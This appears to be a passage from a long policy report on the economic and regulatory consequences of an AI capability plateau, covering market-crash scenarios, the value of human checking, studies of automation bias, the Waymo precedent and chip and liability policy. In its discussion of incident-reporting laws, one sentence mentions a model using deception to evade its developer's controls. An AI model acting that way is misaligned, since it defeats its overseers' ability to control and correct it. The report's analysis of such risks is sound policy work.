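Here r is the return that shareholders require and g is the rate at which they expect profits to grow. A company that will make $10 billion in profit next year is worth about $333 billion if r is 10% and g is 7%. If investors lower their growth forecast to 4%, its value falls by half, to about $167 billion, even though next year's profit is unchanged.

Investors would probably react before a year of flat test results had made a convincing case for a capability plateau. A couple of disappointing releases might be enough. The effect would also reach well beyond AI specialists. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch.

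Orders for equipment would then fall much more than the use of AI. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 servers that last five years, and it expects demand to grow by 50% next year. It orders 50,000 servers for growth and 20,000 to replace old ones. If demand stays flat, it needs only the 20,000 replacements. Its orders drop by 71%, even though its customers use as much AI as before.

Many of the cancelled orders would have gone to Asia. South Korea's exports in September were more than 80% higher than a year earlier, and Japan's were up by a fifth, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026). The AI boom has hidden weak consumer spending in several of these economies, so they would have little other demand to replace the lost orders.

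Circular deals expose chip makers, developers and lenders to the same failure, even though the deals seem to spread the risk. In such a deal, a chip maker might invest in a developer, the developer might promise to rent a data centre for years, and a bank might lend the money to build it because of that promise. If the developer's revenue falls short, it may not be able to keep the promise, so the bank's loan becomes riskier. The chip maker's shares in the developer also lose value, and the chip maker sells fewer chips. The data centre is hard to rent to anyone else if other developers are also cutting back, and the chips inside lose value every month.

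The hyperscalers are better protected. Atsi Sheth, chief credit officer at the rating agency Moody's, told reporters that they entered this investment cycle with plenty of cash, 凤凰网 wrote. Smaller companies that borrow to build data centres, and the private funds that lend to them, would be more likely to fail. An IMF stress test that combined an AI-led market fall with an energy shock and higher bond yields found that most banks could cope but a sizeable share were vulnerable, 后 reported.

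### How much would the economy lose?

The IMF's October *World Economic Outlook* (2026) came with three scenarios for AI, described in *专访IMF研究部世界经济主管*, an interview by 葛 (2026) with the IMF economist Deniz Igan. In the "market correction" scenario, AI fails to raise productivity on time, investors reassess technology companies' prospects, US shares fall by 20% and borrowing becomes harder. An earlier IMF scenario, from January, assumed only a "moderate" fall in share prices, according to Nation Thailand's *IMF keeps Thailand at 1.6% growth; warns on AI stocks bubble*. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how a reversal of the boom would affect the United States.

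| Source | Assumed shock | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, January 2026 | Moderate fall in share prices | World growth in 2026 lower by 0.4 points, at 2.9% |
| IMF, October 2026 | US shares down 20%, tighter credit | GDP in 2028 below the baseline by 1.1% (world), 1.8% (US) and 1.7% (Asian suppliers) |
| Furman, November 2026 | Data-centre boom ends, AI share gains disappear | US growth lower by about 0.5 points in the first year and 0.25 in the second |

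凤凰网 reports that world growth would be up to 1.3 percentage points lower in 2028 in the IMF's worst case. That is a change in one year's growth rate, whereas the 1.1% in the table is the total shortfall in output by 2028.

The IMF's baseline already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). The losses in the October scenario would therefore come on top of some slowdown. The IMF doesn't say how likely the scenario is.

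Furman's estimate is milder largely because most of the equipment comes from abroad. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imports, which don't add to US output. The buildout alone had therefore raised GDP by about 0.3%. Consumers also spend more when their shares rise, and including that extra spending brought the total to 0.6%. Furman's simulation also includes a response from the Federal Reserve. The boom has raised interest rates, and the higher rates have held back housing, so lower rates would cushion a bust.

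The model may still understate the damage. It treats a bust as roughly a boom in reverse, though faster, and has no obvious way to account for a chain of failed loans. Furman presents the result as one model's estimate and says the stock market poses the bigger risk. At the start of the year, US shares were worth 226% of the country's yearly output, compared with 132% in 2001, according to the IMF's *global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026). A 20% fall from that level would erase wealth equal to about 45% of a year's output, or roughly $15 trillion. The same percentage fall in 2001 would have erased 26%. Economists often assume that households cut their spending by two or three cents for each dollar of wealth they lose. On that assumption, the loss of wealth alone could lower spending by around 1% of GDP, although foreigners own some of the shares and would bear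 part of the loss.

The economic benefits lost to a plateau could be larger than the losses from the crash. Georgieva thinks AI could add about half a percentage point to world growth every year for a decade, which would leave output about 5% higher. A plateau wouldn't eliminate all of that gain, because businesses could still learn to use existing models better. But much of it might be lost if the models were too unreliable for most work. The IMF's estimates for 2028 don't cover later years.

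### Could developers profit from a plateau?

A developer that stopped building new models would save a lot of money. Suppose it has annual revenue of $50 billion and spends $20 billion on serving customers and $40 billion on research and training, so it loses $10 billion a year. If progress stops and it cuts research and training to $10 billion, it makes a profit of $20 billion with the same product.

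Companies may also be able to earn more from existing models. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI model developers already account for a noticeable share of the US software industry's output. Yet most firms use AI lightly or not at all. If they used today's models more, revenue could keep growing for years after the models stopped improving.

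But competition could take the profit away. While the best models keep improving, a developer can charge more for being a few months ahead. If improvement stops, rivals and open-weight models catch up, and customers can choose the cheapest. In the example above, a 40% fall in prices would cut revenue to $30 billion and wipe out the whole profit, unless customers bought much more. A developer might keep some advantage through its brand, its customers' data or products that are tedious to replace, but that advantage would have to be large to protect the prices that investors now expect.

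Data-centre owners would do badly in either case, because the $30 billion that the developer saves on research would have been spent on chips and computing. Training and experiments use about two-thirds of AI's power, so if every developer cut them by three-quarters, demand for computing would fall by half. Customers might fill the gap, since their demand was already outgrowing supply in May, but they would have to do so before the equipment became obsolete.

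A reliability plateau would ease the financial pressure on developers less than a capability plateau would. If models kept learning to do harder tasks, each developer would still have to pay for new models to keep up with its rivals, but it couldn't sell the unsupervised work that might have covered the cost.

The evidence of benefits is weak so far. Stanford's AI100 panel judged in November that AI "is not yet paying its way". Carollo and colleagues found small effects on productivity, and they think the recent improvement in US productivity probably began for reasons that predate the spread of generative AI. Furman sees signs of a contribution from AI but calls them "debatable and not large". Businesses may need time to reorganise before the benefits show up in national statistics, as happened with earlier technologies. But investors who need revenue to grow fivefold within the life of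 a chip can't wait long.

### Railways, dot-coms and AI winters

The projected US buildout would be larger relative to the economy than the country's canal, railway, electricity, highway or telecommunications booms, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. Railway investors often lost their money, but their tracks carried trains for many decades afterwards. Telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre in the late 1990s than anyone needed, and later internet businesses used it cheaply. AI chips would be much less useful to later businesses because they may be obsolete within three to five years. The power connections and buildings would last, but they make up only about a third of the cost.

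The AI boom looks safer than the dot-com boom in some respects. Many internet companies of 1999 had few customers and no profits, whereas the hyperscalers have large, profitable businesses that don't depend on AI. Telecommunications companies also built networks that stood mostly idle, while AI data centres have been short of capacity. But shares are now worth much more relative to the economy than they were then. The IMF adds that several important AI companies aren't listed on stock markets and have borrowed money, so their failure could have effects that the dot-com crash didn't.

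The AI winters are the closest precedent for a technical disappointment. Governments cut research grants in the 1970s after early programs fell short of researchers' promises. In the late 1980s, the market for specialised AI computers collapsed when cheaper general-purpose machines caught up with them. Open-weight models could do something similar to today's developers. Neither winter is a good guide to the economic damage, because the sums were tiny by today's standards and few businesses depended on AI. An enormous number of people already use AI products, so revenue would be unlikely to vanish along with the research money if a winter began now.

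### A crash without a plateau

AI shares could also crash while models are still improving quickly. Georgieva lists disappointing earnings, cyberattacks and alarming incidents with advanced models as possible triggers. Higher interest rates alone could cause a crash. In the earlier example of a company worth $333 billion, raising the required return from 10% to 11% lowers the value to $250 billion, even if expected profits don't change. Vamvakidis and Wu give this as one way rising government bond yields could hurt AI companies.

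This happened on a small scale in October. In the week of the IMF's annual meetings, investors worried about borrowing costs and the profitability of AI developers. Chip shares fell, as did the bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, and two Australian data-centre companies postponed their stock market listings, 凤凰网 reported. Some of the fastest technical progress on record came around the same time, so a fall in share prices is poor evidence that models have stopped improving.

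A crash could still cause a plateau. The hyperscalers could pay for most of their current spending from their own cash, but shareholders would probably demand that they cut it, and developers that depend on outside money would not have that cash. If total computing power for AI then grew half as fast, METR's time horizon would also grow roughly half as fast, according to a 2025 estimate by Whitfill and colleagues. In GO-Science's "Slow Burn" scenario, a market correction and a slowdown in progress happen together in 2028, and outsiders could find it hard to tell which caused the other.

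A crash in investment would take time to affect models. Developers could keep using the chips they already had, and bankrupt data centres might rent theirs out cheaply, which would help researchers for a while. Better algorithms could also make up for some of the missing equipment. A six-month crash might therefore barely slow progress. But if investors stayed away for several years, developers would have to replace ageing chips before they could expand, and a plateau would become much more likely.

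## How would unreliable models be used?

If investors withdrew and models stopped improving, businesses would still have the models they already use. A firm can profit from an error-prone model as long as someone can catch the expensive mistakes cheaply. Use could therefore keep growing for years even if reliability didn't improve, as firms found more tasks whose results were quick to check and developers designed products to work around the known weaknesses.

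### What a check is worth

Suppose an agent does a task that would take a person an hour, and gets it right 90% of the time. An employee spends ten minutes checking each result and redoes the failures by hand. The average task then takes 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 16 minutes of human time, a saving of 44 minutes. In general:

time saved per task = p × T − c

Here p is the agent's success rate, T is how long the task takes by hand and c is how long the check takes.

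The firm could skip the check and save the whole hour, but one result in ten would then be wrong without anyone knowing. Checking saves more time overall if each undetected error takes more than 2 hours 40 minutes to fix. If each takes more than ten hours, the firm would do better without the agent than using it unchecked.

| Success rate | Minutes saved with a 5-minute check | 10-minute check | 30-minute check | 50-minute check | Error cost above which unchecked use loses money |
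|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 20 | 0 | −20 | 2 hours |
| 80% | 43 | 38 | 18 | −2 | 5 hours |
| 90% | 49 | 44 | 24 | 4 | 10 hours |
| 99% | 54 | 49 | 29 | 9 | 100 hours |

For a firm that checks every output, halving a ten-minute check saves about as much time as raising the success rate from 90% to 99%. If reliability stalls, better checking tools could therefore make up for much of the missing improvement. They would help less where a proper check means repeating most of the work. These figures leave out the price of the model and the time people spend writing instructions.

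Many firms already use agents with people checking their work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. The paper also cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work to reach a reliability target of 76%, but only 29.6% of the other's.

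### Programmers, call centres and clinics

Time savings in field trials have been much smaller than 44 minutes per hour. In early 2025, METR asked experienced open-source programmers to list tasks they planned to do, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to save them time.

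METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to help. METR (2026) estimated that it cut task times by 18% for the ten programmers who had also been in the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones, but neither result ruled out a small slowdown. The true savings were probably larger, because 30–50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

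*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI saved programmers 6% of their time overall and 12% on tasks where they had expected it to help substantially. These figures are little evidence about the much stronger agents of late 2026, but they show how far the time saved on real projects can fall short of what a success rate suggests, since people also have to explain the task, wait and fit the result into their existing code.

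Call centres are a natural place to use imperfect models, because many questions are routine and a dissatisfied customer can ask for a person. In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put the industry's worldwide headcount 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. Headcount had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, the first such falls since at least 2009. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, which suggests but doesn't prove that chatbots caused it.

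By contrast, Rogelberg (2026) wrote in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that call centre employment outside the United States was still growing rapidly. Both accounts could be right if work is moving from expensive countries to cheaper ones while the world total shrinks. Either way, a 5.3% fall is modest for an industry so exposed to AI.

In medicine, developers can design products around a model's weaknesses by hiding its least certain predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians. On cases where the model was right, the clinicians' treatment decisions were 76% accurate without AI, 81% with ordinary AI predictions and 83% with a system that hid the uncertain ones. Hiding those predictions also reduced the harm from wrong advice overall, but it increased false negatives,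 in which a clinician overlooks a problem.

Errors from unreliable models can get through even when checking is quick, because people don't always check. Looking up a legal case takes minutes, yet *The fluency trap revisited* reports that a January 2026 Bloomberg Law analysis found more than 550 court cases involving citations invented by AI. That count doesn't measure how often lawyers use AI successfully. Axios described research in which service workers failed to check AI output mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

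### Do people keep catching the errors?

The calculation above assumes that a check finds every mistake. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks, which the instructions had warned covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

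A visible failure made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task the agent had obviously failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and most participants were not expert programmers. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

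Such a low catch rate makes checking much less useful. If a ten-minute check finds 40% of errors, the firm in the example starts to lose money once a missed error takes up about 13 hours, only slightly above the ten-hour limit with no check. If the check finds 90%, the limit rises to about 74 hours. Careful checking also takes longer. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it.

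In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (2024), Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues tested whether people become less vigilant as errors become rarer. About 200 people searched cluttered images for a perfect letter T, while a simulated AI drew a box around its guess. The AI was right 50% to 95% of the time, depending on the group. Sometimes the box surrounded an L, an error anyone could spot by looking inside the box. People working with the 50% system almost always caught this error, but those with the 95% system caught it significantly less often. A follow-up experiment found a similar trend that wasn't statistically significant.

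Missed targets were a bigger problem. When the AI failed to mark a T, people were less likely to find it than people who had no AI help. Even so, the participants' overall accuracy rose as the AI got better. Less vigilance reduces the benefit of a better model but doesn't necessarily cancel it. For example, if a model is wrong 10% of the time and people catch 80% of its errors, 2% of results end up wrong. If a better model is wrong 1% of the time and people catch only 40% of its errors, 0.6% of results end up wrong.

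Total harm can still grow if people use the model more. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by 50%.

People also defer to AI on questions they could answer themselves. Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes three experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, with more than 1,300 participants. According to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*, people accepted the AI's answer 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* reports that wrong AI answers lowered accuracy whether or not people were under time pressure or had incentives to do well.

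People can also trust AI too little. In research on fact-checkers described by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, people underused it because they overrated their own information. A firm can therefore lose money by approving wrong answers and by redoing right ones.

There are limits to how much better interfaces and higher pay can help people catch an AI's errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the cost of keeping people vigilant grows without limit as the AI improves. Suppose a careful check always finds the error but takes effort that a worker values at $1. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking changes the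 result in one task out of ten, so the bonus for a correct result has to be at least $10 to make checking worthwhile. At an error rate of 1%, it has to be at least $100.

Employers can counter this by planting errors and rewarding people for finding them. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

People may also lose the skill they need to check the work. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models this with a formula:

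share of cases people must work themselves = γ / (φπ + γ)

γ is how fast unused skill fades, φ is how much people learn from a case in which the AI fails, and π is the AI's failure rate. If γ and φ are equal, people must work 67% of cases themselves when the AI fails half the time, and 91% when it fails one time in ten. The formula assumes that people learn only from the AI's failures. If they also learn by checking correct answers, they need less practice, so the percentages are illustrations rather than staffing advice.

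### The long road to driverless taxis

Self-driving cars are the fullest precedent for the gap between an impressive demonstration and a dependable service. Google began its project in 2009 and soon had test cars on public roads with people behind the wheel. Its successor, Waymo, launched a driverless taxi service for the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body.)

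Waymo grew rapidly once its service worked. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* put it at 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025. By November 2026 it was providing more than half a million a week. Waymo was operating in 13 metropolitan areas by September 2026, according to The Last Driver License Holder's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026), but this was 17 years after the project began.

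The cars now have a strong safety record. Waymo reports 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas. IIHS used separate methods to examine about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The result varied from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

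These comparisons have gaps. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, and Quartz (2026) noted that the cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped. American drivers also have only a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so even 271 million miles is too few to compare fatal crash rates precisely.

Waymo's driverless cars had a good average safety record but kept making a dangerous type of mistake. On 11 November 2026, California barred them from freeways after three entered a closed construction zone and another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. Similar incidents had led to a pause in May, and the company's corrections hadn't solved the problem. Nobody was hurt, but regulators judged the cars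 by this type of mistake as well as by their crash rate.

Waymo's taxis also still rely on people. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) found that remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, about four times per 100 rides. The cars needed help as often per mile as in the previous quarter, even though reported collisions per mile fell, so the taxis can become safer without needing less human help.

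Carmakers took a different approach with partial automation, which works on many more roads but requires a driver to watch constantly. IIHS warns that drivers' attention fades because the job is monotonous, and that many drivers trust the system too much. Firms that use AI agents face a similar choice. They can let an agent do many kinds of work under supervision, or let it work alone on a narrow set of thoroughly tested tasks.

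The comparison with self-driving cars has limits. A car can kill someone within seconds, whereas a person can usually correct a draft contract before anyone signs it. Language models also reach customers over the internet, without new vehicles or local permits, so they can spread much faster. And self-driving cars kept getting more reliable, though slowly and at great expense. If language models stopped getting more reliable, they might never move from supervised to unsupervised work, as Waymo did in 2020.

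### Which jobs would change most?

If reliability stopped improving, a job's exposure to AI would depend less on whether models could do the work than on how easily people could tell when the work was bad.

| Work | How an error usually comes to light | Likely change under a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Tests and failed runs expose many errors | Large |
| Drafts and routine analysis by junior staff | A senior colleague already reviews the work | Large, mainly through less hiring |
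| Simple customer service | The customer complains or asks for a person | Large for routine questions |
| Legal research and clinical notes | An expert compares the result with the sources | Moderate, with people still responsible |
| Treatment decisions and control of dangerous equipment | Sometimes only after someone is hurt | Small, apart from second opinions |
| Care, construction and repairs | Mostly physical work | Small |

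Junior office workers may be the most exposed. A law partner who already reviews a trainee's draft can review a model's draft instead, so the firm saves the trainee's time without adding a new check. Early figures fit this pattern. 이 (2026) reported in *신입사원·콜센터가 위험하다"···AI가 바꾼 선진국 고용 지형도* that Goldman Sachs found in August 2026 that job growth had slowed since late 2022 in industries highly exposed to AI automation, most clearly in call centres and entry-level work. Irwin and Brown (2026) wrote in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI's effect in the United States may be appearing as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment. Higher interest rates also discouraged hiring over those years, so AI's share of the slowdown is uncertain.

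A firm that stops hiring trainees will eventually run short of experienced people to check the models. The shortage would matter more if the models stopped improving, because they would still need checking ten years later.

### A decade of adoption, or most of the value missing?

Some people expect businesses to keep adopting AI for a decade even if models never improve. Most firms still use it lightly or not at all, and factories took decades to reorganise around electricity. The example at the start of this section supports this view. With a ten-minute check, the firm already saves 44 of the 60 minutes, so a perfect agent that needed no checking would save only 16 more.

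Others think most of the value lies in work nobody has to check. Checking limits how much one person can get done. In the same example, an employee completes 3.75 tasks an hour with the agent's help. Even if the agent were perfectly reliable, the employee could complete at most six an hour without shortening or skipping the ten-minute check. Unsupervised agents avoid this limit, and they provide nearly all of the value in work that takes almost as long to check as to do. With a 50-minute check, a supervised agent saves the firm only four minutes out of 60.

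So the two views are partly about different kinds of work. Supervised models could take over much of the work people already do, if the results are quick to check. METR's trials suggest that such work is less common, or the overhead higher, than the simple example implies, though they predate the best current agents. Adoption seems very likely to continue under a plateau, with modest savings in many jobs and large ones in a few. The greater loss would be in new kinds of work that are worthwhile only if nobody has to check each result. A bank can pay people to check an agent's reports on a thousand suspicious payments a day, but not on ten million ordinary ones.

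## What should governments do if a plateau is possible but uncertain?

Governments have to make many decisions about AI before anyone knows whether progress will last. A new regulator needs years to hire experts, and a law can stay in force long after the problem it addressed has changed. Some of the measures now under discussion depend on further progress much more than others.

| Policy | If models keep improving quickly | If models stall while still unreliable |
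|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting, liability, reliability standards, cyberdefence | Useful, but rules need frequent updates | Useful, and easier to keep current |
| Rules triggered by training computation | Catch the strongest models, until methods change | Miss efficient models that are just as capable |
| Approval before release | Could stop a dangerous new ability | Mostly repeats earlier findings |
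| Limits on the pace of capability | Could buy time | Have little to restrain |
| Power plants | Supply new data centres | Can partly serve other customers |
| Public computing centres | Relieve a shortage | Lose most of their value as chips age |
| Job programmes sized for rapid automation | Help people who lose work | Too large, and aimed at the wrong workers |

### Measures worth having either way

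In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument for the measures in the first row. They expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, as electricity did, even if the models improve fast. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and keep working. Because experts will keep disagreeing about AI's future, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that still help, or at least do no damage, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong.

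Narayanan and Kapoor think most resilience policies make sense whether AI remains a normal technology or becomes superintelligent. These policies include protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government, building early warning systems and shielding whistleblowers. The exception is measures that spread AI more widely, such as encouraging open model releases, which would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course. However, changing course would not undo an open release, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

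Which AI failures get reported depends on how the law defines an incident. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, California's and New York's laws define a "critical safety incident" largely by actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. A federal draft doesn't require actual harm, so it would cover more near misses, but it leaves out cases in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls. Neither approach targets everyday errors such as a wrong refund or an invented citation, which would be a large part of the problem if AI plateaued. A regulator could sample these errors instead of asking for a report on each one.

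Liability affects whether a firm checks an agent's work. In the earlier example of an agent that is right 90% of the time, skipping the check saves the firm 16 minutes per task. If a customer loses ten hours to each error, the average harm is an hour per task. A firm will probably keep the check if it has to pay for that harm, and will skip it otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that it can be hard to prove what caused a harm and that fear of lawsuits may discourage useful products. But clear rules can also encourage use. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of small drones, which spread quickly after American regulators settled the rules in 2016.

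Reliability standards would be easier to apply in a plateau because models would be replaced less often. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, a tester needs about 3,000 independent attempts with no failures. If the developer replaces the model three months later, the tester has to start again. The effort would be worthwhile for a model that stayed in use for five years. Standards should apply to particular tasks rather than whole fields, because Narayanan and Kapoor note that risk can vary more within a field than between fields. For example, an insurer might use AI both to read scanned forms and to decide claims, but only a claims decision can ruin someone.

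### Harms that need no further progress

Even if models stayed at today's level, the damage they do could grow as people used them more. Giving the same agents twenty times as many tasks would lead to about twenty times as many serious mistakes.

Criminals can also do harm with current models. AI Governance Tracker's summary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery among the well-documented uses of AI. GO-Science concluded that cyberattacks, misuse of AI's scientific abilities and human dependence on AI could cause significant harm without dramatic gains in capability.

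Cybersecurity is the clearest case. In the spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) pointed out that releasing such a model to the public unannounced would probably have been legal. In early December, the US National Security Agency called for "immediate" upgrades to cryptography standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The organisations at risk would have to make those upgrades even if no better model ever appeared.

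In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan worry less about large technology companies, which can protect themselves better than most, than about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. They want governments to fund AI-assisted testing of these systems and rewards for people who find flaws in them.

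Governments can also cause harm by using unreliable AI. New York City released a chatbot, evidently without proper testing, that told businesses to break the law. A better model might have given better answers, but a few weeks of testing would also have improved them.

### Rules that assume continued progress

Many laws use the amount of computation used in training to decide which models need scrutiny. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold of 10^25 operations. A fixed threshold works badly when developers find more efficient methods. If efficiency improves about threefold a year, then in about two years developers could match a model that takes 10^25 operations today with only a tenth of the computation. The newer model would fall below the threshold despite being as capable.

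A rule based on cost has the same weakness. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model underlying R1. Winter and Bullock would let a regulator set and update the definition, because changing a number in a statute requires a new law. In CFG's plateau story, governments respond to a wave of cyberattacks by banning open publication of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Such a ban would miss a later model that could do the same damage but was trained with fewer operations.

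Requiring approval before release makes most sense when each new model might have a dangerous ability that the last one lacked. During a capability plateau, examiners would mostly confirm what they already knew, though they could still check for reliability. Licensing would still cost money, and the expense would burden small developers most. A legal limit on how fast capability may grow would be less of a burden during a plateau, since it wouldn't restrict developers until progress resumed.

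### Open models and chip controls

A plateau would weaken any control that relies on a few leading firms. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the best models are a few months ahead of publicly available ones at most. If the leaders stopped improving, a rival six months behind would catch up in about six months at its usual pace, though it might take longer if the shortage that stopped the leaders also slowed the rival. After that, restricting only the leaders would not prevent anyone from downloading equally capable models.

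The effect of a possible plateau on US chip export controls is harder to work out. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay republished by Kritik Bakış, former US national security adviser Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman argue that strategy depends on whether AI is heading for superintelligence or a plateau, whether breakthroughs are easy to copy, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. If superintelligence is achievable, hard to copy and China's goal, they would tighten the controls as far as the US can enforce them.

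Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) used the same reasoning to support the opposite policy. It argued in February that scaling seemed to have "hit a wall", so strict controls would deprive American suppliers of the world's largest chip market for little benefit. It also said that Chinese firms were already building capable models on domestic chips. The claim about scaling now looks wrong, since progress was fast that month and has stayed fast. The argument would still matter if progress plateaued later.

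But Georgetown Law's *Diffuse and Democratize* argues that slower progress, with persistent bottlenecks, would make control of chips and data centres more important. The two papers seem to describe different kinds of slowdown. If extra computation no longer improves models, denying a rival chips does little to slow its research. If progress slows because computation is scarce, the countries with the chips stay ahead. In either case, a country needs chips to run models for millions of users, so export controls could slow China's use of AI even if they no longer affected what its models could do. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wants to keep the controls and calls computation the most important ingredient of frontier models.

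If everyone had similar models, whoever used them best would have the advantage. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Chinese policymakers as more interested in efficiency, adoption and physical uses such as robots than in reaching artificial general intelligence first. That seems like good preparation for a plateau, but it's unclear whether it has given China a lead. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* points out that surveys of adoption in the two countries contradict each other. Other countries could also compete on adoption by training workers and opening up government data.

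### Money that a stall could waste

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* lists exponential growth in energy demand among the assumptions built into US AI policy. A government that builds for that growth will lose money if the growth doesn't happen. How much it loses depends on what else it can use what it built for.

Suppose it spends $100 billion on something that will be worth $150 billion if AI demand keeps growing. If demand stalls, it keeps only a share s of what it spent. With a probability p of continued growth, the investment pays on average if:

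p × 50 > (1 − p) × (1 − s) × 100

| Share of the cost kept after a stall | Chance of continued growth needed |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 70% | 38% |
| 90% | 17% |

If AI stalls, a power plant that homes and factories could use instead might keep 70% of its value, and AI chips perhaps 10% after a few years. The economists Karger and colleagues surveyed gave slow progress a 39% chance, leaving 61% for faster progress. At those odds, the plant would be worth building, but the chips would not quite be worth buying. The dollar figures and the shares of value kept are invented, but the ranking wouldn't change much with different ones. Grid improvements look safest, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend them for separate reasons.

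Public computing can go to waste even while AI is booming. Rosa & Roubini (2026) reported that China built data centres so quickly that many stood largely idle and developers cancelled others. Beijing has since tightened approvals and set minimum levels of use, and it is considering a national cloud to pool spare capacity. A government that rents computing for its researchers a year at a time pays more per hour but can stop renting when the year ends.

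Governments can avoid much of the guesswork by designing job programmes that expand automatically when people lose work, as unemployment insurance already does. A government could set up a retraining fund now and release most of the money only if employment in an occupation fell by a stated amount. If AI plateaued, the government would spend little on mass retraining and more on teaching people to check AI's work and on keeping the entry-level jobs that produce future experts.

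### Preparing without proof

Winter and Bullock make the strongest case against waiting to see. They think there is a real possibility that within ten years AI will change society as much as the industrial revolution did. They want governments to build the ability to regulate well at short notice. Recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers all take years, so a government that starts when the danger is obvious will probably finish too late. They don't want strict rules now, because governments have a poor record of predicting technology. For instance, Congress passed a law on home audio taping in 1992, and personal computers soon made most of it obsolete.

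Most of the proposed measures would place little burden on companies. An abandoned US reporting rule would have required about five developers to email the government every few months. The proposals also include outside audits, whistleblower protection and "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a stated event occurs.

They would accept a 95% chance of wasting the money, because even a 5% chance of making the transition go better would be worth far more. But this reasoning could justify almost any expense if the possible benefit were large enough, and the benefit of a given office or programme might be tiny even if AI does transform the world. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations altogether because, they argue, the probabilities are only personal judgements. The dispute matters little for an inspection office that costs a few hundred million dollars, but much more for a hundred-billion-dollar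 building programme.

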